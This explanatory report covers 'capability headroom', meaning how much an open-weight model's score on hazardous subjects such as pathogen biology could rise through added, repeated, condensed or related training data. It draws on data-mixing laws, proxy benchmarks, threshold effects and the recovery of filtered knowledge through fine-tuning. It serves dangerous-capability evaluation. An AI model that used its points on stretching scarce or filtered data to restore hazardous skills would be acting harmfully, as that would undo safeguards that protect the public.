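# Estimating how far a hazardous skill would grow if a model were trained on more data about it

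## What is capability headroom, and how does scarce training data create it?

*Capability headroom* is the gap between a model's current score on a subject and the best score a specified actor could reach by changing the model's training data within a stated budget. Scarce training data can create this gap because a language model's skill at a subject depends partly on how much text about it the model was trained on. That text may be scarce because few people have written about the subject, or because the developer removed it on purpose, as some now do with material relevant to biological weapons. The model may then score low on a test, and that score doesn't show how much the model would improve if someone trained it on more of the missing material.

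Capability headroom matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and train them further. A developer's pre-release tests measure only the version tested, not the versions other people could make from it. Safety frameworks that treat the tested score as a ceiling in effect assume that the headroom is negligible.

### How a model is trained

Developers first split text into *tokens*, pieces about the length of a short word. In *pretraining*, the model works through an enormous collection of tokens and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its prediction error. The model's *loss* is the average of −log p over text held out from training, where p is the probability it gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare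 and colleagues (2026), describes the product of this stage as a base model, which has broad information but is not yet shaped for a particular use.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an open-weight model from November 2026 that was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. A subject's *domain share* is the fraction of the training tokens that comes from that subject. A domain share of 0.01% would still give Beam about 2.4 billion tokens on a subject, equivalent to many thousands of books. A subject with a thousandth of that share would have about 2.4 million tokens, equivalent to about a shelf of books.

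*Mid-training* comes next. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and uses it for any phase between pretraining and the final stages that has a smaller dataset than pretraining but a larger one than the last stage. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its purpose as strengthening chosen abilities, such as mathematics and coding, while keeping the general ones. Developers do this largely by *upsampling*, or raising a subject's share of the data by adding new text or repeating old text.

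The next stages are *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller, targeted dataset, and *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Beam made more than 100 million such attempts over four weeks. Reinforcement learning mostly gives the model practice, while the earlier stages give it text to learn from.

### How a test produces a score

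A dangerous-capability evaluation involves a fairly long chain of choices that affect a model's score. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes the process at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Staff write questions relevant to a harm scenario, with grading guidance for each. They tune prompts and tools on one set of questions and score the model on a separate set. They collect several answers to each question, typically five, and average the grades. A second language model grades the answers, after staff have compared its grades with those of human experts on a smaller sample. People then answer the same questions to provide a baseline for the model's score.

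Other tests dispense with the grader. In several of the biology tests that Reflection AI ran on Beam, each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must select every correct one and no others. If Cᵢ is the correct set for question i and Ĉᵢ the set the model selected, the score over N questions is

S = (1/N) Σ 1[Ĉᵢ = Cᵢ],

where the bracket counts 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Four statements have 16 possible subsets and ten have 1,024, so blind guessing earns almost nothing. On an ordinary four-option question it earns 25%. A rise of ten points therefore means different things on the two kinds of test, and any statement about headroom inherits the peculiarities of the test behind it.

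### The definition, and why it needs an actor

Write S(M) for the score of model M. Suppose an actor a can get hold of data D and has a budget b of money, computing power and labour. Let R be the set of models that a could make from M by training it on D within b. Then

H(M; a, D, b) = max S(M′) − S(M), with the maximum taken over all M′ in R.

H is never negative because the actor can always leave the model unchanged, and a bigger budget cannot lower it. With no budget, H is zero. With an unlimited budget, the actor could train a different and better model from scratch, so H would no longer be informative about M. The useful cases lie between these extremes, where H is undefined until someone specifies the actor, the data and the budget.

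A harmless example shows how much these choices matter. Gleam and MoonBit are young programming languages with very little public code. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) translated 227 hard programming problems into these two languages and seven better-known ones, and counted how often a model's first attempt passed the tests. Four models solved roughly 59–89% of the problems in Python and Java, and 0–1% in Gleam and MoonBit. When the researchers continued pretraining open base models on code from 2,159 Gleam and 262 MoonBit repositories, scores approached 15%.

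Continued pretraining works best on a base model, which does not follow instructions well. The researchers got round this by subtracting the base model's original weights from those of its finished, instruction-following sibling and adding the difference to the newly trained model:

θ_new = θ_base+language + (θ_instruct − θ_base).

Scores then passed 25%.

The headroom in Gleam depends on who is trying to improve the model. It is zero for someone who can query a closed model but cannot train it. For someone with an open model, the public code and enough computing power, it is about 15 points, or 25 or more if they also know the weight-transfer method. A company that paid programmers to write thousands of new Gleam programs would presumably have more still, though the experiment did not test this. These figures are rough, because the models that scored 0–1% were finished assistants, while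 the further pretraining started from base models, one of them considerably smaller. Even so, the range from zero to 25 points is for the same subject and the same set of problems.

### Two other gaps that look like headroom

A model can score below its potential for reasons that have nothing to do with missing data.

A model may have a skill that a test doesn't show, and the most obvious cause is refusal. On one biology test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's released gpt-oss models scored about 0% because they always refused, so the score didn't measure what they had learned. Refusals can also have little effect. Beam refused 4.9% of the questions on an advanced biology test, and excluding them raised its accuracy only from 37.9% to 39.8%. Poor testing can hide skill too. Reflection AI found that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the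 answer template, which made the scoring program treat good answers as missing, so Reflection AI removed the sign before scoring. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out how testers elicited the capability is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends testing models before developers add safeguards and treating even those results as lower bounds.

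Or the model may lack tools and practice. Evaluators use *elicitation* to mean getting the best performance from a finished model, with better prompts, a command line, internet access, or software that lets it plan and revise. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Practice also helps. Reflection AI found that Beam's scores were still rising as it did more reinforcement learning, with no sign of a plateau, so more task training could evidently have improved the released model.

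Neither prompting nor a search tool adds missing knowledge to the model's weights. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that accuracy on a factual question depends on how many relevant documents the pretraining data contained. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a similar dependence across 38 models and 24 scholarly topics. A search tool can partly compensate by fetching the missing document, but clever prompting cannot when the answer doesn't follow from what the model has already learned. Capability headroom refers to the skill a model lacks because its training data contained too little relevant material.

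In practice, the boundary between eliciting a skill and teaching it is unclear. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts fine-tuning as elicitation if the effort is comparable to what a motivated bad actor would make, but says there is no clear point at which to stop. Because fine-tuning can also teach new material, the content of the training data seems a better guide than the name of the method. Examples of the test's format mostly bring out existing knowledge, while text on a subject missing from the earlier training data adds new knowledge. Some cases are still hard to classify. In the Gleam experiment, the weight transfer raised the score by about ten points without adding any Gleam code, which looks like elicitation, but the gain presumably came from Gleam knowledge that the model had picked up from the new data and could not yet use.

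To measure headroom, an evaluator should therefore give M and M′ the same tools and remove refusals from both before subtracting their scores. Otherwise, a fine-tuning run that only removes refusals will appear to have taught the model a lot.

### Three kinds of scarcity

Data on a subject can be scarce because little text exists, because someone filtered or thinned it out, or because practitioners never wrote the knowledge down. Any of these can produce the same low score, but the headroom can differ greatly between them.

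Where little text exists, its supply limits the headroom. In July 2025 GitHub, the main public store of code, held about 400 MoonBit repositories and 2,900 Gleam ones, against 22,200 for Racket, a minor but established language, and 21.5 million for Python. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tests models on five joke or puzzle languages with between 340 and more than 60,000 times fewer repositories than Python, and notes that developers have no commercial reason to train for them. An actor with a reason to do so can collect all the available text quite cheaply. After that, more computing power adds little unless the actor repeats the same text or produces new text, so headroom rises quickly with the budget and then flattens. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest estimating where it might flatten by looking at similar languages with somewhat more data, but their models scored anywhere from 27% to 84% on those,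 so the estimate is rough.

Filtering creates a different kind of headroom, because the missing text still exists and anyone who can find it can train on it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models whose pretraining data was filtered to keep out knowledge related to biological threats. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had already raised the worry, in *The WMDP Benchmark*, that users would put hazardous knowledge back by fine-tuning. The natural comparison is with an otherwise identical model trained without the filter. Its score shows a level that the original data can support, but what the filtered model would need to reach that level is an open question. Accidental removal creates the same kind of headroom, for example when a general quality filter discards most of a specialist literature.

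A developer's account of its filtering is therefore evidence about headroom. Reflection AI removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from Beam's pretraining corpus, but left filters for specific harms to future work. Beam probably has less to gain from training on pathogen biology than a similar model that had never seen the subject.

*Tacit knowledge* is what practitioners know but have not written down. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test of it, with questions whose answers require knowing people in the field or having tried the procedure oneself. Every model OpenAI tested beat 63%, the level of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, though none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. These scores are surprising because collecting more existing text should not help with unwritten knowledge. Some of it must have reached the models,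 either through scattered text or by inference from neighbouring subjects. Models can also extract tacit knowledge from records of behaviour. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), researchers used language models to extract unstated know-how from tutoring conversations and gave it to novice tutors as guidance.

A model can sometimes learn unwritten knowledge, but somebody has to create or obtain a record of it first, and the budget has to cover that. This kind of headroom depends heavily on the actor, because an institution that employs experts could generate such records, while a lone individual with a rented computer mostly could not. It is unclear whether a model could learn hands-on tacit knowledge, such as a feel for when a cell culture looks wrong, from any amount of text.

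Most real subjects mix all of these, with a published core, a restricted or filtered margin, and a good deal of craft.

### Proxy benchmarks and what they leave out

Evaluators cannot publish a test made of instructions for weapons, so they use *proxy benchmarks*, which test harmless knowledge or skill that correlates with the hazardous kind. The best known is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 building it, and it has 4,157 four-option questions on biology (the WMDP-Bio section), chemistry and computer security. The questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge, topics closely related to it and components of it, with sensitive material removed.

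Troubleshooting tests are closer to laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has questions about why a procedure went wrong and what to do about it. On the 107 questions in its 2026 version that need no images, Beam scored 52% and human experts scored 21.1%. On a companion test about human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, and SecureBio puts the median expert's score below 31%. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) considers the virology test much more informative than WMDP and compares many of WMDP's questions to a science quiz.

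According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan. A low score describes only the current model, which might gain that knowledge with more training data. If its score does rise after extra training, the gain may partly reflect skill at the multiple-choice format, such as ruling out implausible options. Tests can also measure little further improvement once models approach full marks, as Ho and Berg found they had on most public biology benchmarks by mid-2025. A model at 95% can gain at most five percentage points, even if more data would improve the underlying skill much further.

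Benchmark scores are also weak evidence of what a person could accomplish with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a real laboratory on standard procedures that stand in for making a virus. Half could use the leading models of mid-2025, and half had only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with models got somewhat further through the intermediate steps, and a pooled estimate put the benefit at about 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Those models were already strong on the benchmarks, but they were more than a year behind today's, so the result doesn't show what current models would do. On tasks done entirely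 at a computer, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found large gains for novices, often to expert level. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accordingly ranks studies of human performance above benchmarks as evidence, but argues for using both.

Headroom on a public proxy such as WMDP can differ from headroom in the hazardous skill it stands for. The proxy is designed to test only knowledge that is safe to publish, and much of that knowledge is already published, so training on more text can raise the score fairly directly. The skill may depend much more on practical know-how that nobody has written down, in which case headroom on the proxy will overstate headroom in the skill. The proxy can also understate it. If a developer has filtered out the most dangerous material on a subject but kept the textbook material that the proxy tests,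 the score will already be high and have little room to rise, while the skill might still grow a good deal.

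## How does a model's skill in a subject depend on that subject's share of its training data?

A model usually gets better at a subject as the subject's share of its training text rises, and the relationship is regular enough that researchers have fitted formulas to it. To estimate how far a hazardous skill could grow, an evaluator needs those formulas to hold at very small shares. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) note in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that even Wikipedia supplies less than 0.1% of the training tokens of OLMo 2, an open model family. A narrow hazardous subject would normally have a smaller share than that, whereas most of the experiments behind the formulas used much larger ones.

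### Counting documents

An early study, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were roughly ten such documents and more than 55% when there were roughly 10,000, so its accuracy a little more than doubled with a thousand times as many documents.

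Human raters who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that rare facts are not harder in themselves. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, once on a full collection of web text and once after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few, and the deletion changed little. The document counts are rough, since only about 60% of the documents in a hand-checked sample contained anything useful for the question.

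The same researchers concluded that collecting more text in general would not help much with rare facts. Facts that are rare in one large collection tend to be rare in the others too, and five times as much text of every kind would improve a model's accuracy on them only slightly. But adding text on one chosen subject can increase the number of relevant documents far more than fivefold.

In the more recent work by Smith and colleagues, the quality of recall follows an S-shaped curve,

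recall ≈ σ(a + b log N + c log f),

where N is the number of parameters, f is how often the topic appears in the training data, a, b and c are fitted constants, and σ is a function that rises from a floor, steepens and then levels off. Size and frequency together explained 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families, and 74–94% within a single family. On such a curve, ten times as much text makes little difference near the bottom, a large difference in the middle and little again near the top. A score close to zero therefore says little about how much text a model would need before it began to improve quickly.

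### Laws that predict loss from the mixture

Document counts suit single facts. For whole subjects, researchers use *data-mixing laws*, which predict the loss on a subject from the proportions of the training data. Converting that loss into a test score takes a further step, with errors of its own. The laws build on the standard scaling law for language models,

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. This formula ignores what the tokens are about. A mixing law adds the shares r₁, r₂ and so on, which sum to 1. The "subjects" in these experiments are mostly broad sources such as GitHub, Wikipedia or a collection of books.

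Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, proposed an exponential form for a fixed model size and amount of training:

Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼ rⱼ).

Here Lᵢ is the loss on subject i, cᵢ is the part of that loss that changing the mixture cannot remove, and kᵢ sets the scale of the rest. The constant tᵢⱼ measures how training on subject j affects the loss on subject i, and a negative value means that training on j lowers the loss on i. They began with models of 70 and 160 million parameters trained on code and general web text, with code making up 25% to 75% of the training data. They then added books, fitted the law to 24 mixtures and predicted the losses for eight others. The average error on code was 0.037, compared with 0.88 for always guessing the middle of the observed range. The errors on books and web text were below 0.01, compared with 0.13 and 0.10 for guessing.

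The mixing law covers only one model size and training length, so *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) points out that extending it to larger models requires more data points along an extra dimension. Ye and colleagues extended it by extrapolating the losses of each small run with ordinary scaling laws, then fitting the mixing law to the extrapolated losses. They used the fitted law to choose a mixture for a model with a billion parameters. Trained on that mixture, the model matched the default mixture's final performance after 73% of the training steps.

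Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BIMIX*, used a power law in two variables, the subject's own share and the number of training steps s:

Lᵢ = (Aᵢ / rᵢ^αᵢ) × (Bᵢ / s^βᵢ + Cᵢ).

Halving a subject's share of the training data multiplies the model's loss on that subject by 2^αᵢ, where αᵢ is a constant fitted for each subject, however long the training has run. This law was fitted to models of about 280 million parameters trained on four mixtures, then used to predict the losses on two further mixtures. On a collection of 22 sources, it explained 97% of the variation in loss for the average source and 79% for the worst. On a cleaner collection of seven sources, it explained 99% on average. Predicting the end of a training run from its earlier stages gave a mean error below 0.2%, but this is an easier task because the mixture stays the same.

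The laws in Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, combine model size, tokens and mixture. Their additive law for the loss on a chosen target is

L = E + 1/(Σⱼ Cⱼ rⱼ^γⱼ) + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where Cⱼ and γⱼ describe how much text from source j helps with the target. Their joint law also lets A and B vary with the mixture, so that a bigger model can benefit more from one mixture than from another:

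A = (Σⱼ Cⱼᴬ rⱼ)^γᴬ and B = (Σⱼ Cⱼᴮ rⱼ)^γᴮ.

The additive and joint laws were fitted to language models of 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, then used to predict the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on seven sources. The additive law's errors ranged from 0.3% on a cleaned web collection to 4.5% on Wikipedia. The joint law cut the Wikipedia error to 2.1% but raised the GitHub error from 1.2% to 2.5%. About 10 to 20 mixtures were enough for a good fit.

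Under the additive law, the best mixture is the same at every scale. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes this as an assumption that the ranking of mixtures barely changes as models grow. Ye and colleagues cite several studies in which the ranking did change, so a mixture that looks best in a small experiment may not be best for a large model.

Shukor and colleagues also fitted their additive law and the exponential law to the same 25 mixtures, then used each to predict results for 59 others. The additive law had errors of 0.12–0.19%, compared with 0.21–0.44% for the exponential. In a similar comparison that included training length, the errors were 0.15–0.26% for the additive law and 0.5–2.3% for the BiMix power law. They attribute the difference to BiMix accounting only for the target source, which treats all other text as equally useful.

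Errors this small require training models on a range of mixtures and fitting the constants carefully. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that existing methods for choosing mixtures set the constants of their underlying laws inaccurately, which made their results inconsistent. An evaluator with a finished model and no control over its training is in a considerably worse position than any of these researchers.

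### Why such laws hold

Until recently, researchers chose mixing laws because the curves fitted the data. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, derive a law from assumptions about what a model has to learn. They treat each subject as a long list of skills whose frequencies fall off as a power law. All subjects share the most common skills, such as grammar and basic arithmetic, and each has its own rare ones. A model can hold only a limited number of skills.

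Suppose the model has learned the xᵢ most common skills of subject i. The skills it has not learned contribute a loss of cᵢ xᵢ^(−bᵢ), where cᵢ is the cost of missing them and bᵢ depends on how quickly their frequencies fall. Training reduces the loss averaged over the whole mixture, so it approximately solves this problem:

minimise Σᵢ rᵢ cᵢ xᵢ^(−bᵢ), subject to Σᵢ (xᵢ − H) ≤ N − H and xᵢ ≥ H.

Here N is the total number of skills that fit in the model and H is the number that all subjects share. Raising one subject's share makes its unlearned skills costlier to the overall loss, so training devotes more of the model's capacity to them and less to the rare skills of other subjects. If the exponents are all close to b and the model is large, the number of skills learned grows roughly as rᵢ^(1/(b+1)) for a subject with a small share. The avoidable part of its loss then falls as

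rᵢ^(−b/(b+1)),

which is a power law in the share.

Capacity is not the whole account. If it were, the best mixture for any target would simply be the target's own proportions, and experiments show otherwise. Dai and Zheng therefore add a term for skills that the model has room for but has seen too few times to learn accurately:

Lᵢ ≈ cᵢ xᵢ^(−bᵢ) + Aᵢ (D rᵢ)^(−aᵢ) + Eᵢ.

The middle term of the loss depends on D rᵢ, the number of tokens on the subject. A subject at 0.1% of a ten-trillion-token run has as many tokens as one at 10% of a 100-billion-token run, so this term would be equal in both, though the part of the loss due to capacity would still differ.

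The test of the law used 64 models with a billion parameters, each trained on a different mixture of 17 sources. The law's average error on held-out mixtures was 1.5%, with five fitted constants per source. The additive law's was 2.2%, with 35 constants per source. The same test doesn't settle whether the exponential or the BiMix power law is better, because BiMix has the lower published relative error (3.0% against 7.0%) but the exponential has the lower published absolute error (0.059 against 0.144).

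Dai and Zheng's derivation also implies that a model learns none of a subject's specialised skills if the subject's share of the training data is below some threshold. Since xᵢ cannot fall below H, every unit of capacity then reduces the loss more when used elsewhere. Below the threshold, adding slightly more text on the subject leaves the capacity term unchanged.

### An example at 0.1%, 1% and 5%

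Suppose someone wants to know how a model's loss on beekeeping depends on the amount of beekeeping text in its training data. The researcher trains several small models with beekeeping at 10% to 50% of the mixture and fits a curve. Here are three candidates, with invented constants and with model size and training length held fixed:

- exponential: L = 2.05 + 0.54 e^(−4.2r)
- additive: L = 1.6 + 1/(0.67 + 1.8 r^0.5)
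- power law: L = 2.0 r^(−0.08)

In the additive formula, 0.67 represents the help the model gets from all other text. The example treats this help as constant for simplicity. At a share of 1%, the exponential gives 2.05 + 0.54 × 0.959 = 2.57, and the power law gives 2.0 × 1.445 = 2.89. The table shows the rest.

| Beekeeping share | Exponential | Additive | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.12 | 2.11 | 2.11 |
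| 30% | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 10% | 2.40 | 2.41 | 2.40 |
| 5% | 2.49 | 2.53 | 2.54 |
| 1% | 2.57 | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| 0.1% | 2.59 | 2.98 | 3.48 |

At shares between 10% and 50%, the curves never differ by more than about 0.01, roughly the size of the smallest errors that Ye and colleagues reported, so experiments in this range could hardly distinguish them. At a share of 0.1%, the exponential and the power law differ by 0.89.

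The predicted headroom differs even more in proportion. Raising beekeeping's share from 0.1% to 5% lowers the loss by 0.10 on the exponential, 0.44 on the additive curve and 0.93 on the power law. A model with a loss of L is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among e^L equally likely ones. That number falls from about 13 to 12 on the exponential and from about 32 to 13 on the power law. An evaluator would therefore conclude that more beekeeping text was hardly worth collecting if they trusted the exponential, but well worth collecting if they trusted the power law.

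The change in loss depends on the absolute change in share if the curve is exponential, and on the ratio between the shares if it is a power law. Raising the share from 0.1% to 1% adds less than one percentage point, so the exponential predicts almost no change in loss. The power law predicts the same proportional reduction in loss as for any other tenfold increase. At shares of 10% or more, experiments rarely vary the share more than a few-fold, so the difference between the two curves is hard to see.

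The example assumes there is enough new text. In a training run of 100 billion tokens, raising beekeeping's share from 0.1% to 5% means increasing the text on it from 100 million tokens to 5 billion. Anyone who could not find that much would have to repeat what they had, which works less well than adding new text.

### What the evidence favours below 1%

Ye and colleagues rejected a power law because its predicted loss goes to infinity as the share approaches zero. Real losses stay moderate, since a model can predict much of an unfamiliar subject from what it has learned elsewhere. The objection is sound at a share of exactly zero but is much weaker at 0.1%, where the power law in the beekeeping example predicts a moderate loss of 3.48.

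Ge and colleagues worked with smaller shares than the others, from 0.07% to 73%, and found that the logarithm of the loss fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the share, as a power law requires. In the four mixtures they used for fitting on the 22-source collection, only 4 of the 88 shares were below 1%. In the two mixtures they held out for testing, 16 of the 44 shares were below 1%, with the lowest at 0.19%, and the predictions were still good on average. This is fairly encouraging evidence for a power law down to about 0.2%. However, it comes from small models and from sources such as company emails and philosophy papers, and Ge and colleagues do not guarantee that the law holds under extreme conditions.

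The additive law avoids both difficulties. The loss it predicts stays finite when the subject's share is zero, because other text also helps reduce it, and if γ is below 1, the loss falls steeply as the share rises from zero. This seems the most plausible shape of the three. But Shukor and colleagues fitted the law only to mixtures in which every source made up at least 10%, so using it at 0.1% means extrapolating a hundredfold. They also assumed an unlimited supply of fresh text from each source, which they acknowledge is unrealistic for scarce sources.

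An exponential fitted at ordinary shares of the training data would therefore probably underestimate how much a model's skill in a scarce subject could grow with more data. A pure power law would overestimate that growth for a subject that is almost absent. Which error matters more depends on the subject's true share, which an outside evaluator often doesn't know.

### Knowledge that appears abruptly

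These curves are all smooth, but Gu and colleagues found cases in which learning was closer to all-or-nothing. They invented biographies of 320,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject and employer, and mixed them into ordinary web text. Because the facts were made up, a model could learn them only from the biographies. It got credit for a fact if it completed a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with exactly the right words.

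A model with 70 million parameters remembered almost nothing when biographies made up 10% to 25% of its training text, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model with four times as many biographies to learn stayed near zero up to 30%, then reached 80% accuracy at 40%. When the share was held fixed, accuracy also stayed near zero as the models grew, then rose quickly past 60% once they exceeded a certain size.

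More training did not make up for too small a share. At a 20% share, the researchers trained the 70-million-parameter model sixteen times longer, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and it still remembered almost none of them. The number of training steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew at least exponentially with the inverse of the share. A power law fitted to the larger shares underestimated the steps needed at 25% by a factor of almost three.

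Their explanation resembles Dai and Zheng's. A model can use each unit of its capacity either to store biographies or to predict web text better. Write p for how often each fact appears within the biographies. Storing biographies then lowers the overall loss at a rate proportional to r p. Using the capacity for web text lowers it at a rate that shrinks as the model grows, because the most useful patterns come first. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as M^(−α), the two rates become equal at a share of about

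r_threshold ∝ 1/(p M^(α+1)).

Storing biographies is the better use of the model's capacity only above this share. Since the biographies all appear equally often, they all become worth learning at the same share.

The formula predicts that the threshold falls quickly as models grow. Gu and colleagues tested this with biographies of varying frequency. The frequency needed for a model to learn a fact fell with model size M as M^(−1.15), reasonably close to the predicted M^(−1.28). They found a similar pattern when they tested three open model families on questions about real people and things, using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for frequency. If the relation held up to 70 billion parameters, ten times the largest model they trained, the small model's 30% threshold would fall to roughly 0.01%. A share from which a small model learns nothing could then be enough for a large one, so Gu and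 colleagues warn against using small models to judge the value of a small body of data.

The threshold also depends on how many different facts the same amount of text covers. Gu and colleagues discarded some of the biographies so that the rest appeared more often. Accuracy rose from near zero to 40% when they kept 56% of the biographies, but stayed near zero when they kept 62.5%. With real Wikipedia biographies, adding summaries of the key facts, at 30% of the length of the original text, increased the number of facts learned twentyfold. The material's share of the training data stayed at 10% throughout. An estimate based on domain share alone can therefore miss a large part of the headroom, because condensing the same material can teach a model much more with the same number of tokens.

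It is unclear how often a whole subject behaves like this. The biographies were uniform by design, whereas a real subject contains facts and methods that differ in frequency and difficulty. Gu and colleagues expect the jumps to combine into a smooth rise in that case, though each fact would still have its own threshold. That would reconcile their results with the gradual rise in the document-count studies, which average over many questions. Gu and colleagues also saw a jump when they trained models to calculate the slope of a line between two points, so the effect is not confined to memorised facts, though it remains untested on harder reasoning.

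Because of thresholds, testing only a small increase in data can be misleading. An evaluator might double a subject's share, see no change in the score and conclude that more data would not improve the skill, when a fivefold increase would have crossed the threshold.

### Help from related subjects

A model can also improve at a subject without any change in that subject's share by learning something useful from other text, which is called *transfer*. The exponential law represents transfer as a negative tᵢⱼ between two different subjects, and the additive law represents it as the contribution of every source other than the target. The BiMix law has no term for it.

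Ye and colleagues estimated these effects among five broad categories of text and found that most were close to zero. Performance on a category depended most on training text of the same kind. But dialogue helped on internet text, and mathematics and code made the model worse at prose. Shukor and colleagues similarly found that the mixture predicted to work best for a single source usually consists almost entirely of that source.

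These categories are very broad, however, and skill at a target with no share of its own can depend heavily on transfer from other data. Shukor and colleagues fitted their law to the loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality dataset that was not among their seven training sources. They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the mixture that the law predicted would work best, which had much more technical question-and-answer text and less raw web text than the standard mixture. The model scored 37% on MMLU, a broad four-option exam, while a model trained on the standard mixture scored 25%, which is no better than guessing. Both models trained on 150 billion tokens from the same seven sources.

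The beekeeping example shows why transfer matters most for scarce subjects. Suppose adding text on insects and farming raises the 0.67 in the additive formula to 0.80. With beekeeping at 0.1%, the loss falls from 2.98 to 2.77, about as much as it would if the amount of beekeeping text increased tenfold. With beekeeping at 5%, the same addition lowers the loss by only 0.10, because the model has already learned more from the beekeeping text.

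Dai and Zheng's account suggests that if subjects share their common skills but not their rare ones, related text can teach a model the basics of a subject but little of its specialised content. They present this assumption as an approximation, and in tests on artificial data their law still fitted well when up to 40% of the rare skills overlapped between subjects. The experiments on broad sources such as GitHub and Wikipedia also provide little evidence about closely related subjects, such as general microbiology and the study of one particular pathogen, which presumably have far more in common. An actor who could not obtain text on a restricted subject might still gain a good deal by training a model on the open literature around it.

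## How far can a small body of data be stretched by repeating it?

Showing a model the same text about four times is nearly as good as giving it four times as much fresh text. If the repeated text is mixed with plenty of fresh general text, the best number of repetitions can be as high as 15 to 20. Past the best number, more repetition makes the model worse at the subject. The mixing laws of Ye, Ge, Shukor and their colleagues don't account for the effects of repetition, because they assume unlimited fresh text.

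The *repetition count* is the number of times the model sees each item of a subject's text during training:

r = h D / U,

where h is the subject's share of the training data, D is the total number of training tokens and U is the number of unique tokens on the subject. Suppose someone has 300 million tokens on beekeeping and wants beekeeping to make up 0.1% of a run of 15 trillion tokens. That share is 15 billion tokens, so the model would see the text 15 billion ÷ 300 million = 50 times.

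A limit on useful repetition therefore also limits how large a share of a training run a scarce subject can usefully reach. One pass through the beekeeping text would make up 0.002% of the run, and 20 passes would make up 0.04%. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens, the same 20 passes would make up 6%.

### The four-repetition rule

The usual rule of thumb comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023). They trained about 400 models, always repeating the whole dataset without mixing in other text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained four times over on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

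They summarised their results by converting repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text:

D_eff = U + U R* (1 − e^(−(r−1)/R*)),

where R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times the original text, 16 passes are worth 10.5 times and 50 passes are worth 15.4 times. No number of passes is worth more than 16 times. By this formula, 50 passes through the beekeeping text would be worth about 4.6 billion new tokens, and further passes would add almost nothing.

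In this formula, repetition can stop helping but can never do harm. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that the formula badly underestimates the loss of models that got worse midway through training, such as those that saw their data 44 times. These models *overfit*, meaning they learned the particular wording of their training text at the expense of text they had not seen. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared repeated runs with a single pass over the same text, and about a quarter of the repeated runs ended with a higher loss than the single pass.

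They also measured the value of a repeated token directly, by asking how much new text would have lowered the loss equally. A token seen for the second time was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after about

2.7 (D/N)^0.24

passes, where N is the number of parameters. That is four to five passes for a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten for one trained on 300. These models had up to 361 million parameters and no weight decay or dropout, two common defences against overfitting, so better-protected models may tolerate more.

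The order of the repeats also matters. When Chai and Xiong trained a model on each portion of the text several times in a row, instead of once per pass, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Shuffling the portions within each pass changed the loss by less than 0.01.

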